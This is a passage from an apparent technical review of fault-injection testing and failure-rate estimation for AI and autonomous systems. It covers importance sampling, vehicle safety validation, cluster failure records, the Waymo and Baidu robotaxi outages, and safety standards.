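For half of the alarms to be real at a base rate of 0.1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%, or one false alarm in 1,050 fault-free tasks. Checking a rate that low takes many fault-free tasks. The testbed experiment had roughly 4,400, in which a detector this good would raise about four false alarms, too few to measure the rate well. Campaigns that concentrate on injected faults tend to neglect fault-free runs.

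A classifier trained on data with too many hazards also gives probabilities that are too high. If the hazards and the normal tasks look the same in operation as in training, and only their frequencies differ, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

odds in operation = odds from the model × (odds of a hazard in operation / odds of a hazard in training)

Suppose a model trained on data with 40% hazards outputs a 90% probability of a hazard, or odds of 9 to 1. The odds of a hazard were 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 in training and are 0.001/0.999 = 0.001 in operation. The corrected odds are 9 × 0.001/0.667 = 0.0135, a probability of about 1.3%. Adding synthetic hazard examples to the training data, as Zeng and colleagues did for the two tree methods, raises the training odds and so makes the correction larger.

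Another approach is to leave the natural frequencies in the test data. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 3,000 hazard cases from the car industry, and tested nine language models on sorting 1,000 of them into risk classes. Rare classes then have few examples, and which model looks best depends on the score used. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest accuracy, 53%, when prompted to reason step by step. GPT-5.5, without that prompt, reached only 42% but had the highest macro-F1, a score that counts every class equally. Across all nine models, the step-by-step prompt raised the share of risky cases wrongly placed in the lowest class from 15% to 41%. Choosing the lowest class too often can still raise a model's accuracy if that class is common enough.

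### Measuring each scenario and weighting it

Engineers can inject faults as often as they like if they keep two quantities apart: how often a scenario occurs, and how often the system fails in it. The overall failure probability is

P(failure) = Σ P(s) × P(failure | s), summed over all scenarios s

The campaign estimates P(failure | s), the probability of failure once scenario s has occurred. The base rate P(s) has to come from another source, usually records of deployed systems.

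Suppose a sensor in the small factory fails in 1% of tasks and a processor fault occurs independently in 0.1%. The engineers run 1,000 tasks in each of the four possible scenarios (neither fault, either one alone, or both) and count a failure when accuracy falls below the required minimum. The results are invented.

| Scenario | Base rate | Failures in 1,000 runs | Contribution to overall failure probability |
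|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 98.901% | 2 | 0.1978% |
| Failed sensor only | 0.999% | 50 | 0.0500% |
| Processor fault only | 0.099% | 20 | 0.0020% |
| Both | 0.001% | 600 | 0.0006% |

The contributions add up to 0.25%. The raw share of failed runs is 672 out of 4,000, or 16.8%, which is 67 times too high.

The estimate of 0.25% has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, nearly all of it from the fault-free scenario, where the engineers saw only two failures. To estimate the overall probability as precisely as possible, they should make the number of runs in each scenario proportional to

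P(s) × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the failure probability in that scenario. In this example, 95% of the runs would then contain no fault at all. The standard error would fall to 0.07 points, hardly better than the 0.08 they would get by watching 4,000 ordinary tasks. If most failures happen without a fault, as here, injection is a poor way to measure the overall rate. The engineers would do better to take the fault-free figure from ordinary operation and keep their injection runs for the other scenarios.

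*TreeFI* applies the same allocation rule to bit flips in neural networks. It groups the numbers in each layer into ranges in which flipping a given bit has a similar effect, and counts how common each range is in normal operation. It injects more faults into ranges that are common or have uncertain outcomes, then weights each range by its frequency in the final estimate. It needed up to 72 times fewer injections than an existing statistical method, and on average 45 times fewer for intermediate values and 11 times fewer for the network's weights.

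TreeFI must approximate p before the campaign, based on how much a bit flip changes the number. A poor approximation makes the campaign's estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every range gets some injections. The estimate is the probability of failure given one random flip, so engineers also need the rate of flips to calculate how often the network will fail.

The manufacturing testbed could have supported a similar plan. Running each of the 13 single-fault scenarios 200 times would have used 2,600 of the 7,290 tasks, leaving 4,690 for fault-free runs and combinations of faults. If a fault made 10% of tasks fail, 200 runs would estimate the failure rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

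### Wrong base rates and linked faults

Keeping the two quantities apart makes some mistakes easy to correct. If the sensor turns out to fail in 3% of tasks rather than 1%, the engineers can recalculate the table without repeating any runs, and they get an overall failure probability of 0.35% instead of 0.25%.

Linked faults are easier to overlook. The base rate for "both" in the table is 1% multiplied by 0.1%, which is correct only if the faults are independent. Suppose half of all processor faults come from overheating that also disables a sensor. Each fault is as common as before, but the two now occur together in 0.05% of tasks instead of 0.001%. The overall failure probability rises only slightly, to 0.28%, but failures with both faults present become 50 times as frequent. If those are the failures that let defective circuits leave the factory, a test that assumes independence would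 miss most of the danger.

Weighting can't correct a failure probability measured under the wrong conditions. In the training experiment at the start of this section, for example, damage from one fault was still present when the next arrived. A fog node still hot from the previous run would cause the same problem. If faults really arrive in bursts, the burst should be a scenario with its own base rate.

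### How many runs are enough

Suppose the engineers want to estimate a failure probability p to within a margin e. For a reasonably large sample, the number of independent runs they need is

n = z² × p(1 − p)/e²

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.576 for 99%. Since p is unknown beforehand, testers often use the worst case, p = 0.5. A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence then takes 9,604 runs.

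Each group of runs that is reported separately needs a large enough sample of its own. *Artificial neural networks for online error detection* (2021) reports 192,000 injection experiments, with an average margin of error of about one percentage point at 99% confidence. That margin applies to subsets of the runs; it would have been about 0.3 points if all the runs had been used to estimate a single proportion.

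A margin of error of one percentage point is too wide to be useful for a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, so relative error is more informative for rare failures. For a failure probability p and n runs, the relative error is the standard error divided by p, or √((1 − p)/(np)). When p is small, this is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million runs if one run in a million fails. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that ordinary random sampling may need billions of runs for failure probabilities near one in a billion.

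Often a test ends without any failure. That doesn't show that p is zero, but it does limit how large p can plausibly be. The probability of n failure-free runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, then, 1,000 failure-free runs show that p is below about 0.3%. Ten show only that it is below 26%.

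For driving, the rule requires long tests. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human drivers in Michigan for comparison, who have about three crashes per million miles. A self-driving car would need to drive a million miles without a crash to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no worse. If it had one crash, it would need about 1.6 million miles. To show that an event happens no more than once in 100 million miles, it would need to drive 300 million miles without one.

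Failing a test that requires a million miles without a crash is weak evidence that a car is unsafe. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would pass only 5% of the time, and a car with a tenth of the human crash rate would pass 74% of the time.

The 3/n bound also covers only the mix of conditions in the runs. If 3,000 runs with injected faults produce no failure, the bound of 0.1% applies to that mix of faults and not to ordinary operation. The bound can still be very useful for a single rare scenario. Suppose 300 runs with both a failed sensor and a processor fault produce no failures. The failure probability in that scenario is then below 1%. If the scenario occurs in 0.001% of tasks, it causes at most one failure in 10 million tasks. Showing this from ordinary operation alone would take 30 million tasks without a failure.

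### Importance sampling

Testing every scenario separately becomes impossible when faults can have any size, start at any moment and combine freely. Importance sampling handles this by drawing each run at random from a distribution in which dangerous conditions are more common than in reality, and then correcting for the difference. The estimate is

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the n runs

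Here xᵢ is all the conditions drawn at random in run i, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of those conditions in real operation, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the test. If the test makes conditions 100 times more common than they are in real operation, a failure under them counts as a hundredth of a failure.

This example reuses the invented factory results, but the injector now switches each fault on at random in half of the runs. A run in which only the sensor fails has a weight of (0.01/0.5) × (0.999/0.5) = 0.04. If each group has about 1,000 of the 4,000 runs and the failures are the same as before, the calculation is as follows.

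| Faults in the run | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.956 | 2 | 7.912 |
| Sensor only | 0.03996 | 50 | 1.998 |
| Processor only | 0.00396 | 20 | 0.079 |
| Both | 0.00004 | 600 | 0.024 |

The weighted failures add up to 10.01, and dividing by 4,000 gives 0.25% again. But the two fault-free failures, out of 672 failures in all, account for 79% of that estimate. If chance had produced only one of them, the estimate would have been 0.15%. The number of failures observed is therefore a poor guide to the precision of a weighted estimate.

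The method is unbiased (its estimates would average to the true probability over many repeated campaigns) only if the test can reach every kind of failure that can happen in reality. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states this condition, which is easy to violate in practice without noticing.

For example, a system might have two unrelated weaknesses, each of which causes a failure in one run in 100,000 under natural conditions. The engineers know about one and design q to trigger it often. Under q, the other causes a failure only once in a million runs, so each such failure has a weight of 10. In a campaign of 100,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that the unknown weakness never appears, and the estimate is then about half the true value. In most of the remaining campaigns it appears once, and the estimate is more than five times too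 high. The average over many campaigns is correct, but an engineer who runs only one will probably get an estimate that looks stable and reliable but is about half the true value.

The ideal q would produce only failures, each in proportion to its natural probability. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), the estimate of the failure probability would then have no random error. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing the failure probability, so practical methods approximate it from examples of failures. According to the survey, they need many examples.

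*ISimDL* (2023) also applies the idea to neural networks, concentrating injected faults where their effects are likely to be noticeable instead of spreading them evenly.

### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

Reliability engineers have long sped up tests by making conditions harsher. In a traditional accelerated life test, as Zheng and colleagues describe, they usually raise one or two stresses, such as temperature or voltage, and then use a model of how the product ages to extrapolate to normal use. Accelerated tests of automated vehicles instead use importance sampling, which makes dangerous traffic situations more common and weights the crashes to correct for this. The weighting requires a good model of how often those situations normally occur.

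Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, built a simulation of natural traffic from recordings of human drivers. They trained a neural network to choose when a nearby vehicle should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability. All other vehicles kept driving naturally. In the basic experiment, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway.

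| | Natural traffic | Accelerated traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test, unweighted | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
| Tests needed | 190 million | 91,000 |

The target was an estimate accurate to within 30% at 90% confidence. In natural traffic this takes about (1.645/0.3)² = 30 crashes. Dividing 30 by the crash rate gives the 190 million tests in the table. The accelerated test needed about 290 crashes because their weights were unequal, so it was only about 2,100 times faster even though crashes were 20,000 times more frequent.

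More crashes in testing can make the estimated crash rate less accurate. When Feng and colleagues trained the network on tests that it was already controlling, crashes became more frequent during training, but the estimated crash rate was too low. Presumably the tests produced many crashes of some kinds and too few of others, as in the tests of the system with two weaknesses. The researchers avoided the problem by keeping the test conditions fixed during training.

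They also tested a real car in simulated traffic on two empty test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each. But Liu and Feng warn that importance sampling can become very inefficient in complicated traffic because the weights vary so much. Many earlier methods could therefore handle only short scenes with a few vehicles.

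*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version of this approach, which combines two kinds of test. The first resembles a driving exam. It covers 14 skills, each with a set of test cases concentrated in the high-risk range, and a single collision means failure. The second estimates a crash rate by importance sampling in a simulated town.

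The open-source driving system tested, Autoware.Universe, passed six of the 14 skills. The skills it failed include unprotected left turns, where it collided in 2.6% of cases, and handling pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, where it collided in 79%. These percentages don't estimate how often the system would crash in traffic, because the testers chose the cases by difficulty, not frequency.

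A car that passes a test case may still fail in similar ones. The car had no collisions in 36 cases where another vehicle cut in. If these were a random sample, the 3/n rule would give a 95% upper bound of about 8% on the collision rate. Liu and colleagues aim for 95% confidence that the car has the skill, but their calculation assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. In the cut-in example, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. Their own results cast doubt on this assumption, because in one roundabout the car got permanently stuck only when another vehicle was in a very specific position relative to it.

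The importance-sampling test ran for about 3,500 laps and gave an estimate of 0.00301 crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. Acceleration wasn't really necessary for a system this unsafe, because at one crash every 330 miles, about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulation would have produced the 30 crashes needed for the precision Feng and colleagues aimed for. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same precision would take 10 million miles.

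The estimate's reliability depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. With only simulated human drivers on the road, Liu and colleagues got 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is only limited evidence of realism, because their method adjusts the rates of human error until the simulated crashes match crash statistics. The adjustment assumes that crashes increase in proportion to errors, which holds only for small changes, so they change each rate by at most a factor of two before rerunning the simulation and adjusting again.

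The car also received the true positions of all surrounding objects instead of simulated camera images. The crash rate therefore excludes crashes caused by missing a pedestrian or misjudging a distance. It reflects the system's decisions in one simulated town, in daytime and good weather.

The rare events in these studies were manoeuvres by other drivers, and none of the studies injected faults into the car. The same mathematics would work for sensor faults or lost messages, but engineers would need to know how often those faults occur, and few factories have records comparable to five years of crash data from a whole state.

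### What search and stress tests can show

Feng and colleagues also trained a network for the simpler purpose of causing as many crashes as possible. In one crash, three vehicles boxed the car in from different sides. This shows that the car can be trapped this way, but not how often three human drivers would happen to do it.

Automated searches for dangerous faults have the same limitation. The 561 critical faults that DriveFI found in four hours can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the program chose them for being dangerous. A search that produces 50 failures in 100 runs may have found conditions that occur every day or never. If the search chooses each run based on earlier results, engineers often don't know the probability q of choosing that run, so they can't calculate its weight. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reviews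 current ways of generating dangerous traffic, including searches for collisions, and argues that reliable evaluation requires both realistic behaviour and realistic frequencies.

Engineers can still use a search result to start estimating how often a system will fail. Suppose they find through a search that a car misjudges gaps in traffic when its data are more than half a second old. They inject delays of that size in randomly chosen junction crossings, and 20% of the runs end in a collision. If they find from vehicle logs that such delays occur in one crossing in 10,000, this weakness alone would cause about two collisions per 100,000 crossings. The total collision rate must be at least that high, since other weaknesses can only add to it.

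A system that passes a stress test may still be unsafe at lower fault rates, because severe faults can trigger protective mechanisms that milder ones don't. For example, a vehicle that loses every message switches to its radar within a fraction of a second. If it loses only some messages, the fallback may never activate, and the vehicle keeps following the one ahead using old data.

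## Failure records from deployed systems

Engineers need failure records from deployed systems to weight test results by how often each fault occurs in operation and, more basically, to check whether the faults they inject resemble real ones.

### Measuring representativeness

Researchers have studied this question most closely for software bugs. *ProFIPy* (2020) recounts that Christmansson and Chillarege proposed injecting bugs into an operating system in the same proportions as its users had encountered them. A later technique, G-SWFIT, imitates mistakes found in released programs, such as a missing function call or a wrong parameter.

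An injected bug can imitate a common mistake and still be in an unlikely place. Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, argued that injected bugs should resemble residual ones, which reach the finished product despite every check during development. Engineers can test for this by planting a bug and running the regression tests that developers repeat after every change. If the tests consistently catch the bug, developers would have removed one like it before release.

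*On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella and Cotroneo, 2013) applied this check to G-SWFIT in more than 3.8 million experiments on three systems. Up to 72% of the injected bugs failed it, and the share depended on where they were in the program.

Bugs that are easy to catch can make a system look better protected than it is. Suppose 72% of the injected bugs are easy to catch, and the system handles 95% of those but only 60% of the rest. The campaign's measured coverage is 85%, although coverage of the bugs that might reach a customer is 60%.

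The check can only rule bugs out, because a bug that escapes the tests may still be unlike any that programmers make. Another approach is to compare the resulting failures with real ones. *Do Injected Faults Cause Real Failures?* (2014) compared 43,742 crash logs from Linux users with failures from 50,000 faults injected into the file system. The injected failures did not match the real ones in the cause of the crash, the system call and the module that crashed. The researchers could not tell whether the faults or the workload caused the mismatch. Crash logs also omit every bug that gave a wrong answer without a crash.

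Regression tests do not help with hardware and network faults, because testing before release cannot prevent a cable from breaking later. For these faults, engineers have to compare the type, frequency, duration and location of injected faults with those in field records.

### Faults that tools leave out

Yu and colleagues compared the failures that occur in AI systems with the faults that existing tools can simulate, though only by type of fault. They searched digital libraries for work on AI failures and fault injection, followed up the references, and collected 160 papers and code repositories from 2001 to 2024. They sorted these into six layers, from what the user sees down to the hardware: service, model, framework, toolkit, platform and infrastructure. They then made the comparison for each layer and looked for gaps.

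The faults found at the service layer fall into five groups: data, development, deployment, network transmission and external attacks. The injection tools cover data, calls to the service's programming interface, network transmission and attacks, but none covers deployment faults, such as an outdated model, a wrong file path or too little processor time. In the small factory, one fog node might still be running last month's model after the others had received a new one. Engineers can test this without a special tool by installing the old version on one node.

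Yu and colleagues think that the developers of injection tools pay too little attention to studies of real failures. Many of those studies, however, are slanted toward problems that programmers meet while writing software, because they draw on Stack Overflow and GitHub. The survey's six layers also leave out the machine that an AI system controls, so the survey doesn't cover failures such as a jammed printer or a worn brake.

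### From 150 incidents to 23 scenarios

The 23 faults injected in the language-model campaign described earlier came from real incidents. *Compound AI System Reliability* classifies 150 incident reports, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies, into 23 failure modes in five categories, and provides one injection scenario for each mode.

| Category | Share of incidents | Most common mode |
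|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 25.3% | Outdated search index (10.7%) |
| Generation | 20.7% | Invented content after poor search results (8.0%) |
| Tools | 19.3% | Slow tool that holds up other components (6.7%) |
| Orchestration | 18.7% | Endless retries or deadlock (6.0%) |
| Integration | 16.0% | Wrong data type passed between components (5.3%) |

The scenarios resemble the kinds of events that happen in practice. In one incident, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new encoding model, but the system kept encoding users' questions with the old one. The service gave fluent answers based on irrelevant documents for nine days before a user complained. The matching scenario silently swaps the same component.

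The scenarios are less representative of how often each failure mode occurs. The eight rarest modes account for 16% of the incidents but 35% of the scenarios, so an average over all scenarios gives these modes about twice the weight they have in the incidents.

Timing is a larger problem. About half of the incidents (51%) were silent: the service passed its health checks while giving wrong results. These took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In the testbed, systems with only basic monitoring recovered in 28.7 minutes on average, and three or more protective measures cut this by 71%, to 8.4 minutes. Unless the researchers measured recovery time from detection, the silent faults in the testbed must have been far easier to notice than those in the field. The reduction may therefore be weak evidence about incidents that last for days.

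Some of these failure mechanisms also apply to factories and cars. A component that replies slowly, whether it is a web service or a person in a control room, can hold up everything that waits for it. In 8 of the 10 timeout incidents, one slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60–80% within minutes. Recalibrating a sensor without retraining the model that uses its data creates a mismatch similar to the one in the search index.

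The frequencies and the remedies carry over less well to cyber-physical systems. A language-model service can repeat a request or return a standard fallback reply, but a vehicle that has entered a junction can't start again. None of the 150 incidents involved parts that wore out or overheated, or a machine that had to stop within 20 metres. The researchers also excluded outages at cloud providers and other external causes unless the system's design made them worse, so their percentages can't show how often a lost network connection disables an AI system.

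### Hardware failures in computing clusters

Clusters that train large AI models provide some of the best recent records of hardware failure, because one broken part can stop thousands of processors and because operators investigate each stop. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists the causes of 678 interruptions to a training job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta.

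| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal bus | 122 | 18.0% |
| Maintenance, operating system faults and reboots | 119 | 17.6% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Invalid numbers and silent corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
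| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Other or unknown | 20 | 2.9% |

Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of the interruptions to hardware. The categories that clearly describe hardware add up to only 65%, so the team must also have counted some of the timeouts, reboots or maintenance as hardware problems. Failure records often involve such judgements. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster with 504 GPUs, notes that operators also take machines out of service because they are slow or as a precaution, so excluded machines cannot all be counted as defective.

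The 37 cases of invalid numbers and silent corruption came from only seven servers. If 37 such errors struck at random among about 4,000 servers, they would almost always hit 36 or 37 different ones. *AIReSim* (2026) likewise cites earlier work in which a small share of servers caused most of the systematic failures. An injector that picks a new machine at random for every fault therefore misses a common case, where one bad machine fails repeatedly.

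In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion suddenly grew by more than ten million. A single flipped bit can't cause this, but gate-level simulations of a GPU produced whole blocks of wrong values.

Salpekar and colleagues also used fault injection to test a tool that finds the server responsible when a job hangs. They injected about 1,500 failures, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. But every injected failure caused a hang, so the test did not cover silent corruption, which took their engineers between several hours and several days to trace.

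Failure rates are harder to transfer from one system to another than failure types. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight per server, would have one interruption every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues report one every 18 minutes at that size.

Published estimates of how often network links fail differ even more. *MCCL* (2026) repeats a calculation in which each link between a server and its switch lasts five years on average, so a cluster with 100,000 GPUs has its first failure within half an hour. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Alibaba found that 0.057% of such links fail per month. At that rate, 100,000 links would produce one failure about every 13 hours. An engineer who took a base rate from one of these papers could be wrong by a factor of almost 30.

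Fault rates also change over time within one company. Faulty GPU computation was once the main cause of interruptions at Meta and now ranks fourth, while problems with devices on the internal bus rose from a negligible share to 18%. Small factory computers run lighter workloads and are exposed to dust and vibration, so their mix of faults will be different again. Cluster records are therefore useful for choosing which types of fault to inject, but they are a poor guide to how often those faults occur in other equipment.

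Failure durations may be more useful. *MCCL* cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. A test that slows a link for 30 seconds would not show what happens when a queue keeps growing for an hour.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described the effects on its driverless taxis in a filing to the state's public utilities commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area.

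Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also ask a remote operator to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. There was little trouble for the first five hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual volume, answers took longer, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

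A queue can turn from harmless to unmanageable with a small change in load. Suppose the operators can answer ten requests a minute. At eight requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At twelve, the queue grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and each new one will wait 12 minutes. Standing cars also hold up traffic, which can lead to more requests. (These numbers are invented, since Waymo published neither its staffing nor the number of requests.)

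The same surge delayed answers on Waymo's phone line for emergency services, the county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported from a later hearing. City dispatchers called the line 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the power cut also disabled mobile phone networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests, and it is unclear how much poor connections added to them.

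Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. His assessment fits the timeline, and it means that testing a single car at a dark signal would have found nothing wrong.

To reproduce the event, engineers would have to switch off the signals in a whole district of a simulated city with hundreds of vehicles, all relying on the same limited group of operators. The run would have to last several simulated hours, and engineers would mainly measure how long vehicles wait for an answer and how many junctions are blocked. A factorial design could vary the number of operators, the number of vehicles and the quality of the mobile network. The vehicles would also have to share the same roads. According to a commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society,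 some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so operators may have needed to free them in a particular order.

### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Baidu Apollo Go driverless taxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, a figure Reuters (2026) attributed to a traffic police officer. Police described a "system failure" and reported no injuries. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that some cars stopped on ring roads, where other vehicles rear-ended them, and that one passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road.

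The same article attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety rule that made the cars stop where they were. Baidu has not confirmed this. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that the service was partly running again, but that Baidu had still not published the cause or its corrections.

If the explanation is correct, the test should cut every vehicle's cloud connection at once, with the cars spread over ring roads, elevated roads and side streets and other traffic behind them. The location and number of cars are essential because a single car that loses its connection and stops on a quiet street has done what its designers intended, and a tester would probably record a success. The passengers' emergency button and the support line should fail in the same run if they depend on the same servers.

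If the servers stayed reachable but sent wrong or late replies, cutting the connection would test a different fault. A car may react sensibly to a lost connection but still respond badly to a wrong instruction. Outsiders can't tell which of the two scenarios to test until Baidu publishes what happened.

A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require automated vehicles to handle such situations with their onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. A test of that requirement would have to include places where stopping in the lane is dangerous.

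### Disengagement reports and incident databases

Few failures leave as much public evidence as these two. Zheng and colleagues set up the DR-AIR data repository because companies treat reliability data as proprietary and universities rarely have their own test facilities. The main field records they discuss are California's reports on self-driving cars and a public database of AI incidents.

The California reports list disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode and the driver takes over. Researchers can combine them with the miles driven to calculate a rate, which few other records allow. But a disengagement is not the same as a failure. A nervous driver who takes over early adds to the count even if the car has no fault, while a driver who notices too late that the car has missed a pedestrian may not add to it. Comparisons between companies therefore partly measure how cautious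 their drivers are. The measure also works poorly for driverless cars, since nobody is on board to take over.

The AI Incident Database draws mainly on news reports. Its three-sentence entry on the Baidu robotaxi failure in Wuhan (*Entity*) records that cars stopped in traffic, that at least 100 vehicles were reportedly affected, and that police reported no injuries. It omits the cause, the duration, the fleet size and the rear-end collisions. The OECD's monitor has a similar, AI-written summary, *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026). Both databases depend on the same few news reports, so the two entries are not independent confirmation.

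Such records can suggest scenarios, but they lack the details needed for a fault model. They also overrepresent visible events. News outlets will report a hundred taxis blocking a ring road, but usually not a factory line that produces bad circuits for a week. Zheng and colleagues add that the field of AI reliability still lacks data on gradual degradation, so a fault such as a camera lens slowly clouding over would be hard to find in any of these records.

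### What goes unrecorded

Near misses rarely enter the records, partly because every record has a threshold. California counts a driverless taxi as stopped if it can't proceed for at least 120 seconds without outside help, so a car that blocks a junction for 110 seconds isn't counted. The count can also include stops that weren't failures. Waymo recorded 1,593 such stops in the affected area during the San Francisco outage, but says some were due to ordinary traffic. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

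Waymo also gave no figure for an ordinary Saturday to serve as a reference run, so nobody outside the company can work out how many of the 1,593 stops the outage caused. The company normally keeps its stoppage data confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that it withheld even the outage figure at a hearing in early January. Waymo released that figure three weeks later.

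Masked faults are also missing from the records, because the service stays correct and nobody investigates. Fault rates estimated from the records can therefore be badly wrong. Suppose a factory's log for one year contains 30 failures caused by sensor faults and 10 caused by network faults. In an injection campaign, the system fails in 5% of sensor faults and 50% of network faults. The factory must then have had about 600 sensor faults and 20 network faults that year, a ratio of 30 to 1, although the ratio of logged failures is only 3 to 1.

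An engineer who mistakes the logged failures for faults and multiplies them by the campaign's failure probabilities will predict 1.5 sensor-related failures a year and 5 network-related ones. Both numbers are too low, and they rank the two types in the wrong order, because the logged failures already exclude masked faults and the multiplication adjusts for masking again.

Avoiding this mistake requires logging the hours of operation and every fault the system detects, including those it handles. Such a log can also give early warning. After the outage, Waymo introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which can go off before operators fall behind in answering them.

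## Test results as evidence in safety assessment

Engineers can use data on how a system responds to faults, and how often those faults occur, to argue that the system is safe enough to operate. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls such an argument an assurance case. It consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for the claim and the reasoning that connects them. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) gives the example of UL 4600, a standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, under which developers should support every safety claim in this way.

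### From a test to a claim

Suppose a transport robot in the small factory steers by camera. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how an injection test might serve as evidence in its safety argument.

| Part of the argument | Transport robot |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the camera fails, the robot stops before it hits anyone |
| Scenario | Camera link cut at a random moment, robot moving at 1.5 m/s, person standing 2 m ahead |
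| Measured response | No collisions in 300 runs, longest stopping distance 1.2 m |
| Assumptions | The real floor is no more slippery than the simulated one, people are at least 2 m away, a failed camera sends nothing, and the factory runs the tested software |

Suppose the camera fails with a person ahead in one trip in 10,000. If engineers inject that failure in 300 independent tests and see no collisions, they can use the 3/n rule to claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of such failures cause a collision. That is at most one such collision per million trips.

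However, the claim is broader than the test. A faulty camera may keep sending its last image, and a monitor that checks only for missing images will let the robot keep driving. If someone steps out 1 metre ahead, a stopping distance of 1.2 metres is too long. More runs of the same scenario would not help with either problem. The engineers have to test frozen images and shorter distances, or limit the claim to what they tested. They can check the assumption about the floor by measuring the robot's braking distance in the factory.

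### What standards and laws ask for

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Role of fault injection |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Voluntary standard for road vehicles | Recommended, and highly recommended for the most dangerous functions |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Voluntary standard for road vehicles | Compatible, for example to study the effects of perception errors |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles | Compatible, especially for hardware errors |
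| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law that does not yet apply to high-risk systems | Compatible; the article requires resilience to faults but does not name a test |

ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults and systematic failures such as software bugs. It grades risks from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most serious. For hardware tests of safety mechanisms, it recommends fault injection at levels A and B and highly recommends it at C and D. A company that omits a highly recommended method has to justify its alternative. This wording is more flexible than Andreasyan and colleagues suggest when they write that the standard requires extensive fault injection.

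ISO 21448 covers hazardous behaviour that occurs even when nothing is broken. For example, a neural network may fail to recognize a pedestrian in fog while the camera and processor work perfectly. Engineers can study the consequences of such an error by hiding the pedestrian from the planning software, as in the junction simulations, but this does not measure how often the error occurs.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies both ideas to AI components in vehicles. It addresses hardware errors, systematic errors and outputs that are not good enough. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before it has the agreement needed for a full standard.

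Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) point out in *CEDAR-42001* that conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI, does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. A company can therefore pass the audit without anyone having tested how its robots respond to a failed sensor.

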